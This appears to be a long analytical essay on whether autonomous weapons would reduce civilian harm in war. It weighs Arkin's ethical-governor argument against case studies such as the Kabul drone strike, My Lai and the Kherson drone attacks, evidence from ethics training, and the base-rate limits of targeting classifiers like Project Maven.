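On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, the youngest two years old. The intended target was a member of ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, who was supposedly about to attack the airport. A few days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and many more Afghans at an airport gate, and the Americans feared another attack.

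A strike cell in Qatar, assigned to stop plots from a distance, mistook an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi for a threat and followed him as he drove, according to Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The team believed that his white Toyota Corolla matched its intelligence and that it had to strike before the car got closer to the airport, The Post Millennial reports. The team watched Ahmadi for eight hours. Three of his children died with him in the strike.

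Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike with a team that interviewed 29 people. He attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", and found no criminal negligence or violation of the law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the habit of noticing what supports an existing belief and discounting what doesn't. Said also found evidence, missed by the strike team, that children were at the site two minutes before the launch.

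Said told reporters that he had weeks to go through the data, while the strike team had to absorb it and decide within hours (Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). Lewis called the strike negligent because he had seen the same pattern in many earlier ones. The two men were partly answering different questions, since Said assessed whether individuals had broken the law and Lewis was talking about an institution that kept repeating its mistakes. Outsiders can't check how strong the original intelligence was because the Pentagon has kept the full report classified.

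### Expectation, lost information, haste and poor pictures

Expectation played a part in nearly all of these cases. The soldiers in Kunar expected an attack, the pilots near Basra expected rockets, and the teams in Uruzgan and Kabul had been warned of an attack before they saw any vehicles. Ambiguous things then looked to them like what they expected. This is what Arkin calls "scenario fulfillment," and he was right to include it. But it can also happen to people who aren't frightened or angry, and software that receives the same warning could also give it too much weight.

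In several cases somebody had the right information, but it didn't reach the person who decided. The analysts knew about the children in Uruzgan, the police recognised the farmer, and the Marines north of the bridge knew who they were. The same may have happened on 28 February 2026, when a missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. The New York Times reported preliminary findings by US military investigators that the United States was responsible and that officers had used outdated data to set the coordinates. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) adds that the school building had once been part of a naval base. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 175 or more.

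Time pressure is harder to judge, because the attackers' own beliefs partly created the urgency. The Kabul team had hours, but it thought a bomb was heading for the airport. In Uruzgan, the commander of a gunship supporting the team warned at 5:31 that he could stay only five more minutes unless he had something to fire at, according to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. But helicopters eventually attacked a convoy that was 12 kilometres away, and the Special Forces could have kept watching it instead.

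Poor images also cause mistakes. Lewis and Ilachinski note that infrared targeting cameras make it hard to distinguish colours, so a crew may miss the red cross on a hospital. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing and lose sight of people walking into the area. In Uruzgan, however, the images were good enough for trained analysts to see children. Those analysts were not in contact with the ground commander, and better cameras would not have changed that. CNA found that drones in Afghanistan, despite their excellent cameras, harmed civilians more often than crewed aircraft did.

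These cases only partly support Arkin's premise that emotion, self-preservation and overload cause much wrongful killing. The drone crew in Nevada and the strike cell in Qatar were in no danger, but the soldiers in Kunar and the team in Uruzgan were protecting themselves. If robots had been there instead, whether autonomous or remote-controlled, a commander could have waited. But an autonomous weapon given the drone crew's description of the convoy would have started from the same false information as the helicopter pilots.

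### What ISAF changed from 2009

International forces in Afghanistan had little success in reducing civilian casualties before 2009. In 2005, at President Hamid Karzai's request, they accepted rules for approving operations, and in 2007 and 2008 ISAF issued orders to its troops on the use of force, but the number of incidents kept rising. Lewis and Ilachinski blame the mistaken assumption that nearly all of the harm was collateral damage, because planning to limit a bomb's blast doesn't protect civilians whom the attackers have mistaken for the enemy.

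In May 2009 an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, by US estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of ISAF soon afterwards, thought civilian casualties were undermining the whole mission. Under him, ISAF began making difficult judgements earlier, when people had more time to think.

One change was to use pattern-of-life checks more. Intelligence staff watched a place long enough to learn what was normal there, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake ordinary activity for preparations to attack. These checks can also mislead, since analysts tend to mark suspected threats and leave out clinics and aid offices. CNA thinks this contributed to the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

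Planners also looked for other tactics that would get the same result. One unit placed snipers in advance so that it wouldn't need air strikes on buildings if it came under fire. Another stopped raiding villages in search of fighters and instead conducted a census with local forces, which helped it learn who belonged there.

ISAF also encouraged tactical patience, which means taking time to check when the decision isn't urgent. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road, apparently to plant a bomb. Nobody was in immediate danger, so the crew moved to look from another angle, saw that the two people were children, and didn't fire. At a checkpoint, a car didn't stop when a soldier fired a warning flare. The soldier noticed that the air was hazy and fired a second flare, and the driver stopped.

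Some fixes came from studying the incidents. In 2009 and 2010, troops were taking more care with air strikes on compounds but continued to bomb gatherings of people outdoors, so ISAF clarified its orders. In another case, forces stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints after a few of them hurt civilians, but this removed one of the few ways to warn a driver, and civilian casualties rose overall.

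Civilian harm from ISAF operations fell by 20% within the first year and kept falling, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. The rate of harm per operation also fell where CNA could measure it. CNA saw no loss of mission effectiveness and no increase in ISAF casualties, and in some settings the missions went better.

This evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. The war was changing in other ways at the same time, and CNA was evaluating measures it had helped design. In January 2011 its analysts noticed that several types of operation were becoming more dangerous for civilians. They alerted ISAF headquarters, which made changes, and the rates came down again. The drop is consistent with the changes having worked, but a few bad months are often followed by better ones anyway.

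Mistakes continued under the new rules. The Uruzgan strike came about seven months after McChrystal's order of July 2009, and the shooting in Kunar more than a year after that. Even so, soldiers' performance depends on how an army prepares and supervises them. If soldiers cause 100 civilian casualties before such reforms and 80 after them, a machine that causes 90 in the same operations is better than the unreformed army but worse than the reformed one.

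Armies can also forget what they have learned. US forces in Iraq reduced shootings at checkpoints in 2005, but nobody applied the lessons in Afghanistan, where soldiers were making the same mistakes. Lewis told the NewsHour that the military "seems to have amnesia". He had seen one special operations unit take great care when its commanders insisted on it, and much less care in Syria when they didn't.

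### The US programme since 2025

In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which was supposed to preserve such lessons. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. It provided for dedicated staff in the military commands, a shared database of incidents and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train people and collect lessons.

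By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026). That month the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed major changes. None of the objectives was fully complete by the September 2025 deadline. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposals, but much of the programme had already gone. Officials had stopped funding the database and holding steering meetings, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs.

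The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence officially survived, but its staff shrank from about 40 in January 2025 to 9 by the end of September, according to the *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new secondary name. Some commands also kept part of their staff. Military.com's *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) had reported that the Army had shut the centre down.

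The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer comply with a civilian casualty policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief declined to draw up a plan to ensure compliance. According to The Intercept (2026), a former head of harm assessments at the centre thought that even the inspector general's report understated the damage, and called it a "whitewash".

Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme (Rose and Allam (2026), *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). At the end of August 2026 the Pentagon was considering whether to restore part of it (Bowman and Fadel (2026), *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). In September the United States sent no delegation when an international group it had helped to found on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters (Allam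 and Rose (2026), *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

It is difficult to say how many people have died because of the cuts. Human Rights Watch thinks the use of old data at Minab suggests a breakdown in safeguards that US forces had built in recent years, but the same mistake might have happened with a full staff. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Without knowing the number and type of attacks, we can't tell from this total whether US forces became more careless or simply attacked more often.

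## Atrocity, refusal and the role of emotion

The people who ordered the strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul didn't set out to kill civilians, but other soldiers have. Arkin's premise about emotion should be strongest in those cases, because a machine can't hate anybody. Whether machines would prevent massacres depends on how many massacres begin with fear or rage, and on how often pity or disgust leads someone to stop one.

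### The 2006 survey in Iraq

Arkin's main figures come from the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, whose Army researchers surveyed US troops in Iraq from 28 August to 3 October 2006. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the commanding general there asked for the study mainly to learn about the troops' mental health and the care they were getting. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. The team also asked about ethics for the first time, so that the Army could improve its training.

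About 10% of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated non-combatants, defined as unnecessarily damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking somebody. In the findings Arkin copied from the report, 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* adds that 41% of soldiers and 44% of marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

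The survey also asked soldiers and marines whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. By Arkin's list, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would, though some of them were probably undecided. A later paper in *The Lancet*, *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), puts the share of soldiers in the same survey who would report such a comrade at only 44%, while Arkin's list implies 55%. The two publications may have treated unanswered questions differently. On either figure, an army that relies on soldiers to report murders will miss many of them.

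Army leaders interpreted the results more kindly. The acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said the troops were not acting on their thoughts about torture. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* went further and stated that troops who had such thoughts did not mistreat any non-combatants. That claim is hard to reconcile with a survey in which one person in ten admitted mistreating them.

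The link with anger supports Arkin's case most. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as those with low levels to have mistreated non-combatants, and the same was true of troops who had seen heavy combat or screened positive for a mental health problem. But even if very angry troops are twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, much of the mistreatment would still come from troops who weren't especially angry. If a third of the troops (an invented share) were very angry and mistreated non-combatants at exactly twice the rate of the others, lowering their rate to match would reduce total mistreatment by only a quarter.

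Even that assumes the anger caused the mistreatment, when combat could cause both. *How Helpful is Anger when Soldiers Return from Combat?*, in Public Health Post, describes anger as a common response to a traumatic event in battle. Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) tried to separate the factors statistically in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*. Aggression had the strongest link with unethical conduct (a coefficient of 0.30), followed by having witnessed atrocities (0.14) and having fought (0.13), while post-traumatic stress disorder had almost none (0.04). This partly supports Arkin, but mistreating civilians is itself aggressive, so part of the link with aggression may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice.

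None of these figures measures murder. The 10% covers hitting civilians and damaging property, and Warner and colleagues explain that researchers chose fairly mild and subjective offences to encourage honest answers. Someone who hits a civilian may never kill one, and a soldier who says he would report a killing may keep quiet if the killer is his friend. Murder is also too rare for a survey of this size to measure. If one soldier in 2,000 had murdered a civilian, a sample of 1,767 would contain about one murderer, who would have little reason to admit it even anonymously. The survey is good evidence that many troops in a hard war held civilians in contempt, but we cannot use it to estimate how many fewer civilians a calmer force would have killed.

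### What 90 minutes of ethics training changed

When the Army repeated the survey in 2007, the answers had hardly changed. The general commanding US forces in central Iraq then ordered a training programme for everyone under him, and Warner and colleagues studied its effect on one infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Leaders showed their direct subordinates clips from war films, including the village scenes in *Platoon*, and used a script to discuss them. Those subordinates then taught the people below them. The brigade held the training between December 2007 and January 2008, about halfway through a 15-month tour. The researchers compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers in the brigade before the training with answers from 421 soldiers about three months after it.

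| Soldiers who said they had done, seen or would do this | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

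The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, but the other changes in the table are too large to explain that way. It is less certain that the training caused them. There was no control group, and the forms were anonymous, so the researchers could not follow individuals. Soldiers whose commander had just explained what he expected might also give better answers without behaving better. Warner and colleagues reply that the survey came months after the training, and that an improvement halfway through a tour is surprising because longer time in Iraq was associated with worse conduct in the 2007 survey.

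Less combat could also have produced some of the improvement by itself, since combat was the strongest predictor of mistreatment in this study. About half of the soldiers in each group said they had been in an attack or ambush, although the group surveyed after the training had been in Iraq roughly three times as long. If those answers cover the whole tour, as the paper's description suggests, the later months were much quieter.

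Even so, an inexpensive lesson may have cut some abuses by half or more. Arkin wrote in 2010 that it seemed unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the law of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. His doubt had some basis, since over a third of soldiers still didn't say they would report a killing after the lesson. But soldiers' conduct towards civilians seems to depend a good deal on what their officers tell them, and an army can change that without using robots.

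### Passion, orders and policy

People commit atrocities out of rage, because a superior tells them to, or because their government wants civilians killed or driven out. Removing emotion from whoever fires the weapon directly addresses only the first of these causes.

On 19 November 2005, a roadside bomb killed a marine in Haditha, Iraq, and his squad then killed 24 Iraqis, including women and children in their homes. While the investigation was still open, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Backs Soldiers’ Actions in Raid* reported that the squad was suspected of killing unarmed civilians. The killings look like an act of rage and revenge, but the squad's leader, Frank Wuterich, maintained that he had believed the houses were hostile and had told his men to shoot first and ask questions later. Prosecutors dropped most of the charges, one officer was acquitted, and Wuterich eventually pleaded guilty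 only to negligent dereliction of duty. No court settled why the marines fired. A machine would not have wanted revenge, but one ordered to treat the houses as hostile might have killed the same families.

Rage, orders and policy all contributed to the massacre at My Lai. On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company entered this Vietnamese village and killed 347 unarmed people by the US Army's estimate, or 504 according to the Vietnamese memorial. For weeks mines and booby traps had been killing and wounding men in the company, who rarely saw the enemy. A booby trap had killed a sergeant two days earlier. The company's captain, Ernest Medina, had told the men that civilians would have left for market by seven in the morning and that anyone still there was the enemy. Witnesses disagreed about whether he also told them to kill women and children, and a court martial acquitted him. Lieutenant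 William Calley did give such orders, and had his men shoot villagers they had herded into a ditch. Higher command measured success by the number of enemy dead. The Army first announced that 128 enemy had been killed, although the company had captured only three weapons.

A machine would not have resented the booby traps, but it could still have received Medina's statement that everyone left in the village was the enemy, and Calley's order to shoot. It would have produced a high body count for commanders who wanted one, possibly faster than the soldiers did.

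The clearest case of atrocity as policy is Kherson, a Ukrainian city on the Dnipro River, where Russian drone pilots on the opposite bank have hunted civilians since July 2024. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN-appointed Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 people and more than 300 videos, 124 of which the investigators matched to a location. The pilots dropped explosives on people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus, and on ambulances that came to help. When two drones approached a woman walking her dog, she hid under a bush, and they dropped explosives to her left and right. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 dead and 1,405 injured between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

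Most of the attacks took place in daylight, and video from the drones' own cameras showed people who were plainly civilians, so these were not cases of mistaken identity. The investigators found that the attacks followed an organisational policy and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Russia did not answer their questions, and they could not check its allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks because it did not cooperate. ZMINA's *Russian drone attacks on civilians amount to crimes against humanity* (2025) reports that by September 2025 they had found drone attacks on civilians along more than 300 kilometres of the river. According to the Washington Examiner's *UN report accuses Russia of crimes against humanity in Kherson drone strikes*, a later UN report covered three provinces and described the attacks as part of a coordinated policy to drive civilians out.

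The pilots had nothing to fear from a woman with a dog. Emotion may have played a part, because Telegram channels linked to their units posted the videos with music and taunts, which suggests contempt or enjoyment. But the policy could be carried out without emotion. According to one post, "any movement is a target" in the "red zone" around Kherson, a rule that very simple software could follow. Kherson is also a difficult case for critics of autonomous weapons, because a person watched a clear picture and chose each victim, and this human control did nothing to protect the victims.

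### Carpenter's objection and the history of cold violence

The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected to Arkin's kind of argument on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. She thinks it overestimates how much individual soldiers' failings contribute to war crimes and underestimates how often states order their troops to commit them. The journalist Zack Beauchamp had already answered that this is true of dictatorships, but that democracies don't generally launch campaigns of extermination and at least nominally punish abuses. He thought robots programmed by a democracy could still eliminate crimes committed out of rage.

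Carpenter replied with two datasets. Alexander Downes studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found democracies more likely than other states to target civilians, because voters press their leaders to win quickly. James Morrow scored treaty violations in 20th-century wars. He found that the type of government alone did not predict attacks on civilians, and that states complied less with the rule protecting civilians than with any other law of war he examined. Many of these wars predate the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so the results may be a poor guide to what a democracy would order today. But Carpenter's argument requires only that elections do not guarantee lawful orders, and the data support that.

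Her objection is strong against the claim that machines would make war in general less atrocious, because the worst killing of civilians has usually been carried out as policy. It is weaker when an army's orders are already lawful, because the remaining crimes are mostly those that soldiers commit on their own initiative, and Arkin's machines might prevent some of them.

In *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, Dawes (2022) argues that atrocities come from systems rather than personalities. After the Holocaust, researchers looked for traits that set the perpetrators apart and found none that millions of harmless people didn't share. Dawes, who has worked with war criminals from the Second World War, describes how armies trained ordinary men to overcome their inhibitions in small steps. This is a good argument against blaming a few sadists,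 but a weaker one against Arkin, who is mostly concerned with what battle does to ordinary people and includes bad orders among his causes of atrocity.

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept that hatred and excitement cause atrocities, but point to a long record of killing by calm people. They call this "cold violence", a phrase from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. An organisation sorts people into a category, treats everyone in it as a target, and divides the work so that nobody feels responsible for the result. During the Second Boer War, for example, British forces swept the countryside in systematic drives, counted the killed, wounded and captured as a weekly "bag", and cleared out women and children along with anything else that could sustain the guerrillas. Tens of thousands of civilians died in the camps where the British confined them.

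Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons encourage the same habits. Software has to reduce people to a category before it can attack them, and someone wrongly placed in that category cannot show that he is harmless. According to Utrecht University's summary of the article, the people running the weapons also feel less responsible as targeting becomes a computerised routine.

The historical cases prove that calm people can commit enormous crimes, which refutes the idea that removing emotion prevents atrocity. They don't prove that calmness makes people crueller. In South Africa the decisive step was to treat a whole population as the enemy, and angry troops might have carried out the same policy with even more deaths. Renic and Schwarz say that systems are not always harmful, and mention that the law of war is a set of standard rules. A weapon that targets only warships is also systematic,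 but it has little in common with the drives in South Africa.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that the machines don't decide anything and only carry out the targeting rules that people have given them. Renic and Schwarz answer that engineers train modern software rather than writing out its rules, so its behaviour is harder to predict. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) continues the dispute. But even Heller's description is alarming when applied to policies like the one in Kherson, because such a policy requires a machine that reliably carries out a criminal rule.

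### Soldiers who refuse

Some of the men at My Lai refused to take part. James Dursi would not fire into the ditch when Calley ordered him to, and Robert Maples would not use his machine gun. Paul Meadlo obeyed in tears. The refusals probably saved few people, because other soldiers did the shooting.

Hugh Thompson, a 24-year-old helicopter pilot, achieved more. He was scouting for the infantry when he saw heaps of bodies and soldiers shooting the wounded. He landed between a group of soldiers and villagers hiding in a bunker, and told his two crewmen to open fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. He then called in other helicopters to fly the villagers to safety, and his crew pulled a living child out of the ditch. Back at base he reported what he had seen, and the order to stop the killing followed.

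Thompson's fury moved him to intervene. Arkin treats anger only as a cause of crimes, but anger at a crime can also make someone stop it. Thompson also came from outside the company, so he hadn't lost friends to the same booby traps or heard Medina's briefing. He could also see the whole village from the air. A machine could have the same advantages, but it would need a rule requiring it to intervene.

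Officers can also fail to refuse. Nathaniel Fick, a Marine officer in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, didn't object to an order declaring everyone at an airfield hostile, and his marines then shot children there. Providence's *Kevlar for the Soul* recounts that he later acknowledged this as his failure. Such failures to object are presumably more common than cases like Thompson's.

Soldiers can show more mercy than the law requires. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, although the law allowed him to shoot. Such acts mostly save enemy soldiers, so if machines took over these decisions and this mercy disappeared, a count of civilian deaths would not show the change.

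Refusal matters most when it spreads. In Petrograd in March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next rather than do it again. Other regiments joined them, and the Tsar abdicated within the week. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters, but his superiors replaced him, and the troops went in and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. Nobody has a reliable count of how often soldiers refuse such orders, and historians are more likely to write about the times they did. But a ruler with an army of identical machines would not have to worry about disobedience spreading from one regiment to others.

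### Marshall's claim that most soldiers did not fire

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed that only about 15% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy during an engagement. If that were true, refusal would be far more common than these examples suggest. Arkin repeats the figure, adding that 80% had the opportunity to fire, and treats it as a sign of how hard it is to turn people into fighters. But if most soldiers avoid shooting, their reluctance is a major restraint on killing, and machines would remove it.

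Historians have good reasons to distrust Marshall. He said he had held group interviews with about 400 infantry companies (Arkin says 400 men). Roger Spiller, a military historian who examined Marshall's papers in the 1980s, found no sign in the surviving notebooks that he had collected statistics on who had fired. An assistant who had attended many of the interviews did not remember Marshall asking about it. Robert Engen later read questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the war, and found few complaints about men who would not shoot.

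Even an accurate firing rate would not measure mercy, because a rifleman may hold his fire when he sees no target or is keeping his head down. More recent evidence also makes a general refusal to kill look unlikely. In *The impact of reported direct and indirect killing on mental health symptoms* (2010), 40% of 2,797 US soldiers back from Iraq reported killing or being responsible for killing. This doesn't directly contradict Marshall, who was writing about firing rates in a different war. The study also found that soldiers who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, alcohol abuse and anger, even after accounting for how much combat they had seen. Their distress may make some reluctant to kill again, but anger may make others more dangerous to civilians.

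### An obedient machine under two commanders

If a commander gives only lawful orders, replacing soldiers with perfectly obedient machines prevents the crimes that soldiers would commit on their own initiative. It also removes some of the mercy soldiers show to people they could lawfully kill, though this does little harm to civilians. If the commander gives criminal orders, there are no soldiers to refuse them, as Dursi and Maples did at My Lai, or to intervene, as Thompson did.

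The trade-off can be put in symbols. Suppose that soldiers would murder $a$ civilians on their own initiative, that the criminal orders they receive would kill another $b$ if everyone obeyed, and that obedience is partial, so that only a share $c$ of those people die. Soldiers then kill $a + cb$ civilians, and perfectly obedient machines kill $b$. Leaving honest mistakes aside, the machines do less harm only if

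$$a > (1-c)\,b$$

Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers kill 10 people without being ordered to ($a$ = 10) and carry out 90% of the killings that criminal orders demand ($c$ = 0.9), while machines carry out all of those killings and no others. If criminal orders would kill 20 people, soldiers kill 28 and machines kill 20. If criminal orders would kill 200 people, soldiers kill 190 and machines kill 200. Machines kill fewer people as long as criminal orders would kill fewer than 100 ($b$ < 100), so an army whose commanders give few criminal orders and whose soldiers rarely refuse them could gain from using machines.

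However, $b$ may change when armies adopt autonomous weapons. A commander who expects his men to refuse, or to talk afterwards, has a reason not to give the order. Calley needed other men to help him kill on that scale, and the campaign in Kherson needs a pilot for each drone. With autonomous weapons, one officer and a few technicians might be enough. The technicians could also refuse, but the officer would have fewer people to persuade, and they might never see the victims. Losing human refusal would do the most harm in the states most likely to give criminal orders.

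Arkin replies that a machine does not have to be obedient. The ethical governor could veto an unlawful order, and robots could report abuses by the soldiers around them because they have no friends in the unit to protect. Such reporting would be a real improvement in an army where nearly half the soldiers wouldn't commit to reporting a killing.

The governor would help most when a lieutenant orders a crime that his state forbids, because the state would set the machine's rules. A government that wants to empty a city would leave the governor out or rewrite its rules. Even against a lieutenant, the protection would be incomplete. Software given Medina's description of My Lai would have labelled the villagers as combatants before checking any rule, and people could override a refusal. Armies are also unlikely to buy a robot that would threaten to shoot their own troops to protect civilians,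 as Thompson did.

Reports also help only if someone is willing to act on them. Thompson reported the massacre on the day it happened, and his superiors kept it from the public for more than a year. A machine's recording would have been harder to dispute than a pilot's word, but his superiors could have hidden that too. The drones in Kherson recorded their attacks in detail, and the Telegram channels published the videos to frighten the people who remained.

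## How well machines tell combatants from civilians

A machine that carries out only lawful orders will still kill the wrong person if it mistakes a civilian for a combatant. Arkin designed his ethical governor to leave recognition to other software, which he assumed would work well. Armies and manufacturers often sum up such software's performance in a single accuracy figure, which can be badly misleading.

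### What a 90% accurate classifier does

Suppose 20 of a town's 1,000 residents are combatants, and software that classifies each resident as a combatant or a civilian is right 90% of the time for each group. It flags 18 of the combatants and misses two. It also clears 882 of the 980 civilians but wrongly flags the other 98. An officer who receives the list of 116 flagged people has more than five civilians on it for every combatant.

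The list is so bad because civilians in the town outnumber combatants by 49 to 1. Statisticians call the share of combatants in the population the base rate. If $p$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of combatants that the classifier flags and $f$ the share of civilians that it flags, then the proportion of flagged people who really are combatants is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to different towns and classifiers, with the numbers of people rounded.

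| Combatants per 1,000 people | Classifier is right | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 | 99% | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 200 | 90% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Using the mediocre classifier in a place where a fifth of the people are combatants improves the list about as much as cutting the classifier's error rate by 90%. Overall accuracy can also make useless software look good. A program that labeled everyone in the first town a civilian would be 98% accurate but would never find a combatant.

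Soldiers who were right 90% of the time would also flag 98 civilians if they judged everyone in the town, but they seldom do that. They mostly judge people who have already attracted attention, perhaps because shots came from their house, and combatants are more common in that group. Software makes it easy to screen everybody. The Hoover Institution describes military AI models as finding "the needle in the haystack of data", but at the same error rate, screening more civilians means wrongly flagging more of them.

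Somebody can check a flag before it leads to an attack. If a second, independent check is also right 90% of the time, it cuts the number of civilians on the list from 98 to about 10 and leaves about 16 combatants. More than a third of the people still on the list are then civilians. But if the checker looks at the same blurred video and makes the same mistakes as the software, all 98 civilians stay on the list.

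### Tests on tanks, missiles and plans

The best-known figures for a system in use come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later expanded to other data. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, an early version identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives figures from around early 2024, when Maven identified objects with a success rate of about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The system did worse outside deserts because its training data contained a lot of desert.

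The tests probably used different images and objects, so the drop from 80% to 60% doesn't mean that Maven got worse. The comparison with the analysts is more useful, but it seems to cover only how often each side identified an object correctly. Without the number of false alarms, nobody can calculate how many civilian lorries Maven would have labelled as tanks. Maven has also changed a great deal since then. According to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), it could process about 1,000 targets a day before its operators added large language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. If the share of mistakes stayed the same, the number of mistaken targets would also have risen fivefold. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which covers Somalia among other subjects, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

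A 2021 US Air Force test shows how suddenly recognition can fail. Engineers had given an experimental program images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle, and testers then asked it to find several missiles from almost directly above, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. The program was right only about a quarter of the time but reported 90% confidence, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

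The false confidence is more dangerous than the low score. A commander can ignore a program that is right 25% of the time and reports 25% confidence. But if Arkin's governor had a certainty threshold of 80%, this program's guesses would have passed it. A program is well calibrated if it is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. Engineers can measure calibration on familiar images, but good calibration there doesn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

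Simpson's test had no human comparison group, although a trained analyst would probably have recognised a missile from a new angle. The program was also experimental and trained on very little data, whereas modern recognisers learn from far more varied images. More data would have fixed this failure, but it can't cover everything, because wars keep producing things that nobody has photographed, such as home-made armour or a street after a week of shelling.

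The Air Force also compared AI with human staff at planning in trials in 2025 and 2026. In the trial that Breaking Defense (2025) covered, the AI was faster than the people but got some of the plans wrong. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports similarly mixed results. (A hallucination is a confident statement that a model has made up.) These trials provide little evidence about how well AI tells combatants from civilians, because a plan can match the right aircraft with the right bomb and still send them to a house that intelligence has wrongly identified as a target.

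Most of these tests measure whether software can recognise an object, but the law of war requires attackers to judge whether a target is military or civilian. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes Maven as a "digital spotter" that flags things like enemy vehicles and equipment. A tank is nearly always military, so recognising one largely settles its status. Recognising a car doesn't establish whether its driver is a civilian. In Kabul in 2021, the American team correctly identified Zemari Ahmadi's car as a white Toyota Corolla but was wrong about who he was.

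A classifier's judgments of status are also difficult to test, because engineers need images whose correct labels are known. For missiles, they can put one in a field and photograph it. For people in a war zone, the labels would usually come from analysts, who make mistakes and often never find out. If analysts had labelled the Uruzgan convoy as enemy fighters and nobody had investigated, a program that made the same mistake would have been marked correct.

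### Decoys and disguises

Software that identifies targets must cope with enemies who try to fool it, as well as with unfamiliar angles and weather. Armies used dummy tanks long before computers could recognise tanks. In a US exercise in 2020, a program searching satellite images picked out a tank, soldiers confirmed it, and the system passed the target to a rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a decommissioned tank, but Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* describes an inflatable one in what appears to be the same series of exercises. An inflatable tank is a reasonable practice target, but an enemy would also use one to make an attacker waste missiles, and if it stood next to a block of flats, a strike on it would harm the people living there.

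Computer scientists can also design small patterns that make a particular classifier misread an image without a person noticing anything odd. These patterns work less reliably outdoors, where distance and light keep changing, and defenders can train the classifier to resist the ones they know about. Different tricks fool people, so a person and a classifier working together may be harder to fool than either alone.

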